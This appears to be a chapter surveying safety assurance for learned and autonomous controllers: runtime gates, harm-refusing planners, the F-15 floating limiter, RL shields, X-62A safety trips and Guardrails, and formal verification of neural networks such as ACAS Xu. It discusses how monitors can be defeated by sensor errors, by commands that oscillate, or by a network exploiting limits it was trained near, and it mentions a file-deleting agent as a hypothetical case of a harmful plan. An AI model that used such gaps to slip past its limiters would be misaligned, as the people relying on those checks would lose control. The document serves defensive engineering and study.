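At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the vehicle covers 1 metre before the brakes take effect and 10 metres while braking. The gate must therefore act no later than 11 metres from the obstacle. At 20 m/s the distance is 42 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the gate checks the distance ten times a second, it must also allow for the distance the vehicle travels between checks, which adds another metre at 10 m/s.

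Engineers can verify a program this simple thoroughly, however complicated the vehicle's planner is. The guarantee still depends on accurate measurements and a correct braking law. The next table shows what happens at 10 m/s if the gate follows the formula exactly but one of its assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong | Distance left when the brakes take effect | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
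| Nothing | 10 m | 0 |
| The distance sensor reads 1 m too far | 9 m | 3.2 m/s |
| The speed sensor reads 9 m/s | 8 m | 4.5 m/s |
| The planner accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 10 m | 2.5 m/s |
| Wet ground halves the braking | 10 m | 7.1 m/s |

Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst case. If they always assume wet ground, the gate acts at 21 metres, and on a dry day the vehicle stops about 10 metres earlier than it needs to. No margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle. If a neural network supplies the distance from camera images, the gate can't react to an obstacle the network misses, and neither can a monitor that uses the network's output.

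A safe action must also be available. Braking may be dangerous if a lorry is following closely, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Rushby cites flight control as the classic example of a system with no safe alternative to normal service, so a fallback for an aircraft must be able to fly it.

Finally, no command may reach the motors or brakes except through the gate. Rushby explains that ordinary proofs about layered software do not establish this, because they show that each layer does what the layer above needs, but not that it does nothing else. A hardware fault can also defeat a gate. One weapon required so many independent codes before release that its designers put the chance of accidental authorisation below 2⁻⁴²⁹. But because of how the program compared the codes, a single stuck bit in the processor would have made every comparison succeed.

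### Refusing plans that cause harm

Even a perfect gate enforces only the rule its designers wrote. Rushby cites a study of 197 potentially serious faults that engineers found during late testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Only 3 were coding errors, and the other 194 came from problems in the specifications. The specification is easy to write in the braking example, where harm means hitting the obstacle, but much harder for an agent that can do many different things.

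*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed that a planner should refuse plans that cause harm, much as a safety kernel refuses unsafe commands. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not injure people or, through inaction, allow them to come to harm.

Suppose someone asks a software agent to free up disk space. Deleting every file would achieve the goal. Weld and Etzioni's planner accepts a constraint called "dont-disturb", followed by a condition that the plan must not make false if it was true at the start. For each file, the condition might be:

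exists ∨ backed_up

The planner already tracks the effects of each action, so it can detect that deleting a file without a backup would break the constraint. It can look for another plan, such as making a backup first, and if it finds none, it gives up the goal. A weaker constraint, "restore", lets the agent disturb something temporarily if it puts it back afterwards. Neither constraint requires the agent to prevent harm from other causes, so they omit the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction.

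Weld and Etzioni named the definition of harm as the first of their basic questions, and with "dont-disturb", whoever writes the conditions must supply that definition. Under the condition above, the agent may delete a file that has a backup, even if another program is using it. A rule against injuring people would be far harder to write, because the planner would need to know every way its actions could injure someone. The method assumes a complete and correct model of what actions do, which the engineers of Earth Observing-1 did not have even for one satellite. The agent also cannot avoid all side effects, because almost every useful plan changes something its user did not mention.

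## Limiters around neural networks, from the F-15 to learned pilots

An aircraft's structural limits are much easier to write down than a rule against causing harm. Engineers know roughly how many g (multiples of normal gravity) the airframe and the pilot can withstand, and an accelerometer measures g directly. In the 2000s, NASA relied on such limits to fly neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. Some of these networks kept learning in flight, so nobody could check their final weights beforehand.

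The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to help pilots fly damaged aircraft. Bosworth argues in *F-15 IFCS* that such a system could make survival depend less on skill and luck. A conventional controller is designed for an intact aircraft, and engineers cannot prepare a separate one for every kind of damage.

### A network that learns during the flight

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the F-15 project's second design. A reference model first converts the pilot's stick movements into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would show. An inverted model of the aircraft then calculates how the control surfaces should move to produce that rotation, whereas an ordinary model predicts the rotation from the surface movements. Conventional feedback corrects for the difference between the desired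 and the actual rotation.

If part of the tail jams, the inverted model still describes an undamaged aircraft, so its answers are wrong. The network looks for patterns in the remaining error and learns to add a correction of its own:

U = WᵀB

B lists the network's inputs, such as the pilot's pitch command and the angle of attack, and W lists the weights. Bosworth shows a simplified network for pitch with only seven weights. During the flight, the weights change at this rate:

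dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

Z is a learning signal calculated from the error, and G sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weights in the direction that should reduce the error. The second pulls them back towards zero, more strongly as they grow. Suppose there is one input, fixed at 1, and L is 0.1. If the error never changes sign, the weight settles at 10 or −10, where the two terms cancel, and a larger error only makes it get there faster.

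The engineers had a stability proof for this learning rule. It used a Lyapunov function, a single number that behaves like the system's energy and shrinks whenever the errors are large. The proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. But Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the theory gives neither the size of the bound nor the time needed to reach it. The error could therefore stay bounded and still grow large enough to break the wings. The proof also covers only the equations, not failures of the computer running them.

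### What engineers could check before a flight

The project's first design included a simpler kind of network, whose weights engineers fixed before flight. This network estimated 26 coefficients that describe how the aircraft responds to the air and to its controls. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a report from NASA's Dryden and Ames research centres, sets out what verifiers should check in such a network.

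The training data must cover every condition in which the network will operate. For a network that helps with landing, that includes the positions of the flaps and landing gear as well as speed and altitude. As a rule of thumb, the number of training examples should be the number of weights divided by the acceptable error. A network with 500 weights and an acceptable error of 1% would need 50,000 examples.

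Verifiers should also examine the rule for ending training. Training may stop when the error falls below a threshold, after a set number of rounds, or when the network has almost stopped improving. Mackall and colleagues warn that a low average error does not show that the network has learned the whole range of flight conditions. A network may also stop improving because it is at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error, although a very different set of weights would give a lower one.

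Next, verifiers compare each output with the physically plausible range. Engineers can "clip" an output outside this range by replacing it with the nearest permitted value, although the clipped value may still be wrong. Finally, in a sensitivity analysis, verifiers change an input slightly and measure how much the output changes. A sudden jump between two training points suggests the network has learned something odd there.

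The test data should be separate from the training data, but even separate data can make a weak test. In the sample that Mackall and colleagues print, the network trains on sideslip angles of 2 and 5 degrees, among others, and the test includes 3.5 degrees. The correct answer for 3.5 degrees is the average of the answers for 2 and 5 degrees, and the rest of the sample follows the same pattern. Passing this test would show that the network interpolates smoothly between the training points, but not that the aircraft behaves that way there.

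These checks mostly assume fixed weights. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann proposed monitoring the uncertainty of a network's output as it learns in flight. Their tool uses the data seen so far to estimate how probable different weight values are, then calculates an error bar that should contain the correct output with 95% probability if the errors follow a normal distribution.

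Gupta and Schumann simulated three cases. With an undamaged aircraft, the network's correction was small, and the error bar widened briefly while the network adapted. With a jammed control surface, the correction and the error bar were much larger. In the third case, the surface jammed at an angle that left the aircraft nearly unstable, and the network's output had large oscillations and a very wide error bar. In another simulation, by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the error bar widened after a failure and narrowed again as the network learned from further pilot commands.

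The tool could therefore warn that a network was still adapting. But according to Jacklin and colleagues, it cannot distinguish a local minimum from the best solution, so a network that has converged on a poor solution may still have a narrow error bar. They also found model checking poorly suited to this kind of learning, because the weights and the aircraft's motion vary continuously. Engineers can round the values to get a finite number of states, but the search may then miss important states.

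### The floating limiter

The learning network ran on a single computer, while the F-15's flight controls had four redundant channels. The engineers worried most about a hardover, a false command that moves a control surface quickly to its limit and holds it there. The pilots also required that the aircraft depart from steady flight by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways if the network disengaged.

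The first safeguard was a set of fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration, roll rate and altitude. If the aircraft exceeded any of them, the conventional controller took over. In a simulated nose-up hardover, it took over at 6 g, which was too late because the aircraft was already rotating and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a sideways test, the acceleration never reached the limit, so the safeguard did not act. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

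The engineers therefore added a limiter that acted on the network's commands, before the aircraft had time to respond. It worked as follows:

1. The limiter keeps a window of permitted values around the network's current command. Within the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window follows the command, but much more slowly than the command can change.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. The limiter holds it there, starts a timer and tells the network to stop learning.
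4. If the command stays at the edge for too long, the conventional controller takes over.

For pitch, the timer ran for a tenth of a second. Before any simulated damage, the window moved at 1 degree per second squared each second, so its edge moved by only 0.1 degrees per second squared in that time. A sudden false command could therefore have very little effect beyond the edge before the network disengaged. In the simulation that had reached 10.5 g, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g.

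In another simulation, with a failure that made the aircraft less stable, acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage was more than twice the design limit. The engineers repeated such tests with one hardover per run, moving it half a second later in the manoeuvre each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They generally did not fly any condition in which a simulated load exceeded 80% of the design limit.

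The limiter prevented pilots from pulling back the stick faster than the window moved, although they could still fly normal manoeuvres such as steadily tightening turns. In a few simulations, typically those with the most severe failures, the limiter disengaged the network during a legitimate manoeuvre or almost as soon as it had started. These disengagements stopped when the simulations replayed a human pilot's recorded stick movements instead of scripted inputs, because the pilot compensated better for the damage. In flight, according to Bosworth, the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

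The method is weaker for severe failures because a badly damaged aircraft needs large, rapid corrections, which look much like a hardover. The engineers let the window move 50 to 90 times faster in pitch once the tail had jammed, which they could do because they had chosen the simulated failure themselves. On an aircraft with real damage, something would first have to recognise the damage and select the right limits.

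The limiter also did little to stop harmful commands that kept changing direction. Bosworth reports that with a jammed tail surface, the network reduced unwanted rolling during pitch manoeuvres but made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. The window allowed fast changes as long as the command did not persist in one direction, so an oscillating command could stay within it.

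### Shields for learned controllers

The F-15's engineers tuned the limiter in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed shielding, which instead derives the limits from a written rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. The program has to make mistakes to learn, which is a problem if a mistake can destroy the machine it controls.

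The shield's designers write a safety rule in temporal logic and convert it into an automaton, as SPIN does. They combine the automaton with an abstraction of the machine and its surroundings, and treat the result as a game. The controller chooses an action, and the surroundings then respond in the worst way the abstraction allows. An algorithm removes every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which every available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to remove. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of the remaining states.

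For a toy example, suppose an aircraft must stay at level 1 or higher. At each step the controller can change the rate of descent by one level per step, anywhere from a climb of one level to a descent of two. A gust may then push the aircraft down by one more level. Working backwards gives these limits:

| Current motion | Lowest level from which the aircraft can stay safe |
|---|---|
| Climbing or flying level | 1 |
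| Descending one level per step | 2 |
| Descending two levels per step | 4 |

Suppose the aircraft is at level 4, descending one level per step, and the controller commands a descent of two levels per step. A gust could then leave it at level 1, which the rule still allows. But even if it slowed to one level on the next step, it would reach level 0, so the shield blocks the faster descent. The shield works both during and after training, whatever the network has learned. If real gusts can push the aircraft down two levels, the table is wrong and the guarantee doesn't hold.

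Shields, floating limiters and Simplex are all forms of what aviation engineers call run-time assurance. ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard describes an arrangement much like that of Simplex.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, note that fallback controllers are safe but likely to disrupt the mission, so the system should not switch to them too readily. They used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch. This may reduce needless interventions, but it also gives up much of the appeal of runtime assurance, because if a learned monitor switches too late, even a verified fallback may be unable to save the aircraft.

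Engineers have also put conventional monitors around learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested such a monitor with a neural network flying a simulated fighter. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used drones to stand in for spacecraft. Neural networks steered the drones, and a monitor enforced limits on their position and speed.

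### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental controllers. AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023, agents flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Re-verifying a learned pilot from scratch after every change would have been impractical at that pace.

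The aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the 1990s, remained unchanged. They monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

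AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the aircraft came close to a limit, because the automatic trips are separate from the switch. The pilots would also have had little time to react, since the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision.

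A safety trip takes control away from the agent completely, which ends the manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler limiter on the X-62A. Their model of the aircraft has eight continuous quantities. Dividing each into 100 values would give 10¹⁶ states, far too many for a shield like the one above. Their program, Guardrails, instead simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position, over and over during the flight. The manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, and the program calculates how close it would bring the aircraft to any limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

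command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest margin during the simulated turn, and β sets how early the program intervenes. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises from close to 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup takes over. If the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, the backup commands a roll away from it at 10, and λ is 0.8, then the combined roll rate is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so the aircraft does not roll.

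Singletary and colleagues flew 14 tests in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position, in one case repeatedly for ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the altitude limits or entered the forbidden area. The measured acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The researchers still report a 100% success rate. Singletary runs a company that develops this technology, so an independent test would be valuable.

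Guardrails modestly reduced performance. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails did not prevent this because the researchers had not set a limit for it.

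These tests do not show how often the limiter would intervene in normal flight, because the pilot was trying to provoke it. They are still relevant to learned pilots, since the method does not depend on where the commands come from. A determined test pilot may even test the limiter harder than a trained network would. But a network might find a weakness that would not occur to a pilot, especially if its training rewards flying close to the limits.

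The Air Force has since given learned pilots more to do. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two test programmes in April 2026. In one, AI agents used infrared sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The other included tests of "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, according to Tinker Air Force Base. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

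### Where a limiter is enough

Limiters have carried over to learned systems better than the other methods that engineers used on symbolic agents. Model checking the Remote Agent's executive required a readable program, and checking an agent's beliefs required an explicit list of them. A limiter requires a description of the aircraft and its fallback, but not of the network. Engineers can also test a limiter without waiting for the network to fail, by inserting false commands or asking a pilot to misbehave.

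Aviation also suits limiters unusually well, because aircraft already measure the quantities that matter, such as speed, altitude and acceleration, and engineers have decades of flight data to base the limits on. The flight models still have errors. ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, quotes a member of the X-62A project on differences between the first AI flights and the simulations. But engineers can measure such differences and allow a margin for them.

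The fallback is harder to carry over. On the X-62A, the fallback is ultimately a person. Test pilots were still on board to disengage the AI in February 2026, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The Air Force also wants to use learned pilots on uncrewed aircraft, which will need an automatic fallback for every situation that the safety pilot now handles. The F-15 project also had an easier case, because its engineers only simulated the damage and the conventional controller took over a healthy aircraft. On a damaged aircraft, the fallback would be the controller that the network was meant to improve on.

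A limiter also cannot prevent a mistake that stays within the limits. During an intercept, an agent can follow the wrong aircraft without exceeding its limits on speed, altitude or acceleration. To prevent this, the limiter would need its own reliable way to identify the target.

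## Proving properties of a neural network directly

Limiters cannot catch every mistake, so engineers also want proof that the network itself makes the right choices. Researchers can now prove this for some networks, but they had to replace most of what made model checking practical for symbolic agents.

### What a model checker could leave out

SPIN needs every variable to have a finite range, but a network that advises on collision avoidance takes in distances, angles and speeds, which vary continuously. Engineers could choose 100 values for each of five inputs and run the network on all 10 billion combinations, but it might still give a wrong answer for inputs between those values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and even two values for each would give more than 10⁹²⁴ combinations, which is too many to test.

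The Ames group could also discard the Lisp code that did not affect the locks. But in a fully connected network, each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so almost any weight can affect any output, and engineers cannot isolate a small part that matters for one requirement. SPIN's method of skipping redundant orderings of concurrent steps doesn't help either, because a network computes its layers in a fixed order.

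What a network does offer is simple arithmetic, apart from the function that each unit applies to its sum. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to analyse.

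### Bounds and case splits

Take a toy network with two units, where x lies between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. One approach is bound propagation, which carries a range of values through the network layer by layer. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range contains every true output. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if such an overestimate satisfies a property, the network must satisfy it too. But an overestimate can violate a property that the network satisfies, so a range that includes values above 1.5 does not show that y can exceed 1.5. The range is too wide because it ignores that both units depend on the same x and can never both output 1.

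Case splitting removes the slack and gives the exact range of y. If x is positive, the first unit is on and the second is off, so y = x. If x is negative, y = −x. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1, so the requirement holds. If the requirement had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the same split would have led to a counterexample such as x = 1.

Bounds that keep track of x can do better than plain intervals. For x between −1 and 1:

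x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

−x/2 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/2 + 1/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 without splitting. In larger networks, even these sloped bounds usually become loose after a few layers. If the verifier can't determine whether the property holds from the bounds for the whole input region, it splits on one unit or cuts the region in two, and computes tighter bounds for each part.

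A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier can succeed only if its bounds rule out enormous numbers of them at once.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. For an early prototype, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

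The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It scores each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that the developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the points tested.

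Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, works roughly as follows:

1. Like SPIN, it looks for a violation of the requirement, which here means a single input.
2. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the connection between them. This leaves linear equations and limits, which it can solve with the simplex method, a standard algorithm unrelated to the Simplex controller design.
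3. It picks a ReLU whose two variables do not match, corrects one of them and repairs whatever the correction has upset.
4. If the same ReLU needs correcting five times, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where that ReLU is on and a case where it is off.
5. If all the variables eventually match, Reluplex has found a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the requirement holds.

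Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs, because the tighter limits then settled the rest. It solved all eight simple test problems, while none of five general-purpose solvers solved more than three within four hours each.

Katz and colleagues then checked ten requirements, some on many networks and some on only one. The times below exclude runs that timed out.

| Requirement | Held | Counterexample | Timed out | Total time |
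|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situations: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 in each | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 hours |
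| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
| Three other requirements, one network each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 hours |

The 35 counterexamples to the second requirement were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was wrong, much as a proof about the Remote Agent's camera would have verified behaviour the project did not want. The single counterexample in the sixth row was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The developers planned to retrain the network and would then have to repeat the other checks.

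Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the advice. Around one of their five test points, Reluplex proved that changing the inputs by up to 0.025 each could not change the advice, but it found a change of up to 0.05 that did. Proving robustness over a larger region around another point took four hours. Most later work on verifying networks concerns this kind of property, because specifying it requires only the correct answer at one point.

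### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, and it is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

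A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. For the harder half of the proof, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn a well-known NP-complete puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result for each clause is 0 if all three of its parts are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these results. Some extra ReLUs keep every input close to 0 or 1. The total can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether an output can reach a given value would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

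Like state explosion in model checking, this result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be much easier to verify. For the first requirement in the table, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

None of the ten requirements is that the aircraft avoid each other. Jeannin and colleagues had studied collision avoidance in 2015 for an earlier controller of the same family, which still used a table. Katz and colleagues describe that work as a search for regions of the input from which no collision could occur. A table makes this easier because it has a finite number of entries, so analysts can in principle compare each one with the safe regions. Katz and colleagues hoped to combine the two analyses to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

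*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows that the networks do not always prevent a collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. The paper studies the closed loop, in which the networks advise, the aircraft turns, and the networks advise again a second later. Its assumptions are generous: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

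Bak and Tran worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed any collision they found with the original networks and unrounded values.

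The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed as well. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was already too late. The original table might have done no better there. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into it. In a third, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs.

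Random simulation would have found some of these collisions, but not the most surprising ones. For aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found about 17 collisions per batch. The aircraft was flying slower than 453 feet per second in all of those collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe within narrower limits. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it never collides with an intruder flying straight. The proof, which took 32 minutes, covers only a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, but engineers could build that rounding into the real one. The size of the networks hardly matters because the method only has to run them. However, it needs a small number of inputs, so it would not work for a camera image.

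Some researchers now verify the closed loop as a single network, which joins the controller to a model of the machine and a function that measures safety or stability. They prove that one step from any permitted state leads to another permitted state. Repeating the argument covers a run of any length, as with the recoverable states in Simplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of this kind with a neural controller for a small drone. The best two tools settled all 80 questions. But the model of the drone is a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs do not show how closely the model matches a real drone.

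### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. For each question, a tool is given a network and a requirement, and must prove that the network meets the requirement or find a counterexample within a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in its main track.

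The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It uses sloped bounds like those in the toy example, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds as much as possible, and splits when they are still not tight enough. It uses graphics processors to compute many bounds at once. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Bak and a colleague wrote it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and none of its answers turned out to be wrong.

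Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and many took only a second or two. Reluplex had needed almost three hours on average for each network it verified against the first requirement. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware, but the methods have also improved in nine years.

| Task of the networks | Parameters per network | Questions settled by the best tool |
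|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Sorting larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The 94% is not the chance of verifying any given network. Almost a third of the questions come from the sentence classifiers, which are tiny, and this raises the figure. The designers of some test sets removed the easiest questions, which lowers it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is large, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of its units either on or off for every allowed input. For traffic signs, no tool proved any requirement, and all 36 answers were counterexamples.

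Bound propagation on its own now works for very large networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates a system on networks with up to 13.6 million units. But computing bounds for a network of that size is easier than computing bounds tight enough to prove a useful property.

Engineers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but the network loses some accuracy. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe sorts small pictures into ten classes. It classifies 57% of the pictures correctly, and for 35% of the pictures the tools can also prove that changing every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels (out of 255) would not alter the answer. With a limit of 2 levels, the figures for a similar network are 84% and 66%. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has to accept either more mistakes or a guarantee that covers only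 smaller changes.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an unfinished tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

These counts understate the problem, because a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One test set contains vision transformers, networks with the same basic design as language models. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements, while the winner proved 123. No other tool found a valid counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the designers of the test set had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT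 also gave ten wrong answers on two other test sets. Its 200 proofs are therefore doubtful, and 123 is a safer estimate of how many of these requirements tools can prove.

SobolBox shows even more clearly that a good score is weak evidence of soundness. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and may report that a requirement holds if none of them violates it. Its author acknowledges that this is not a proof. Yet on ACAS Xu, SobolBox got credit for 115 requirements it reported as holding, with no wrong answers.

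Some test sets have known answers. One converts logic puzzles into networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Four tools solved all 100 of its questions, but a simple baseline tool got 14 wrong. Another contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find, and it revealed the winner's only error.

Rounding is a subtler problem. Most verifiers analyze a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so the network's real output can differ slightly from the one in the proof. Katz and colleagues already had to check Reluplex for accumulated rounding error at regular intervals. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a requirement only when a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a requirement while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

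Since 2026 a counterexample has to meet the conditions on the input exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases can still depend on the computer's arithmetic. The arithmetic matters little if the network satisfies the requirement by a wide margin, but a proof with almost no margin may not hold on the machine that runs the network.

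In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. But the winner proved only 62% of the requirements, which each allowed every pixel to change by a single brightness level. A language model with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times as large. Its transformer design also makes the bounds harder to keep tight than in a plain ReLU network, because it multiplies computed values by each other and not only by fixed weights.

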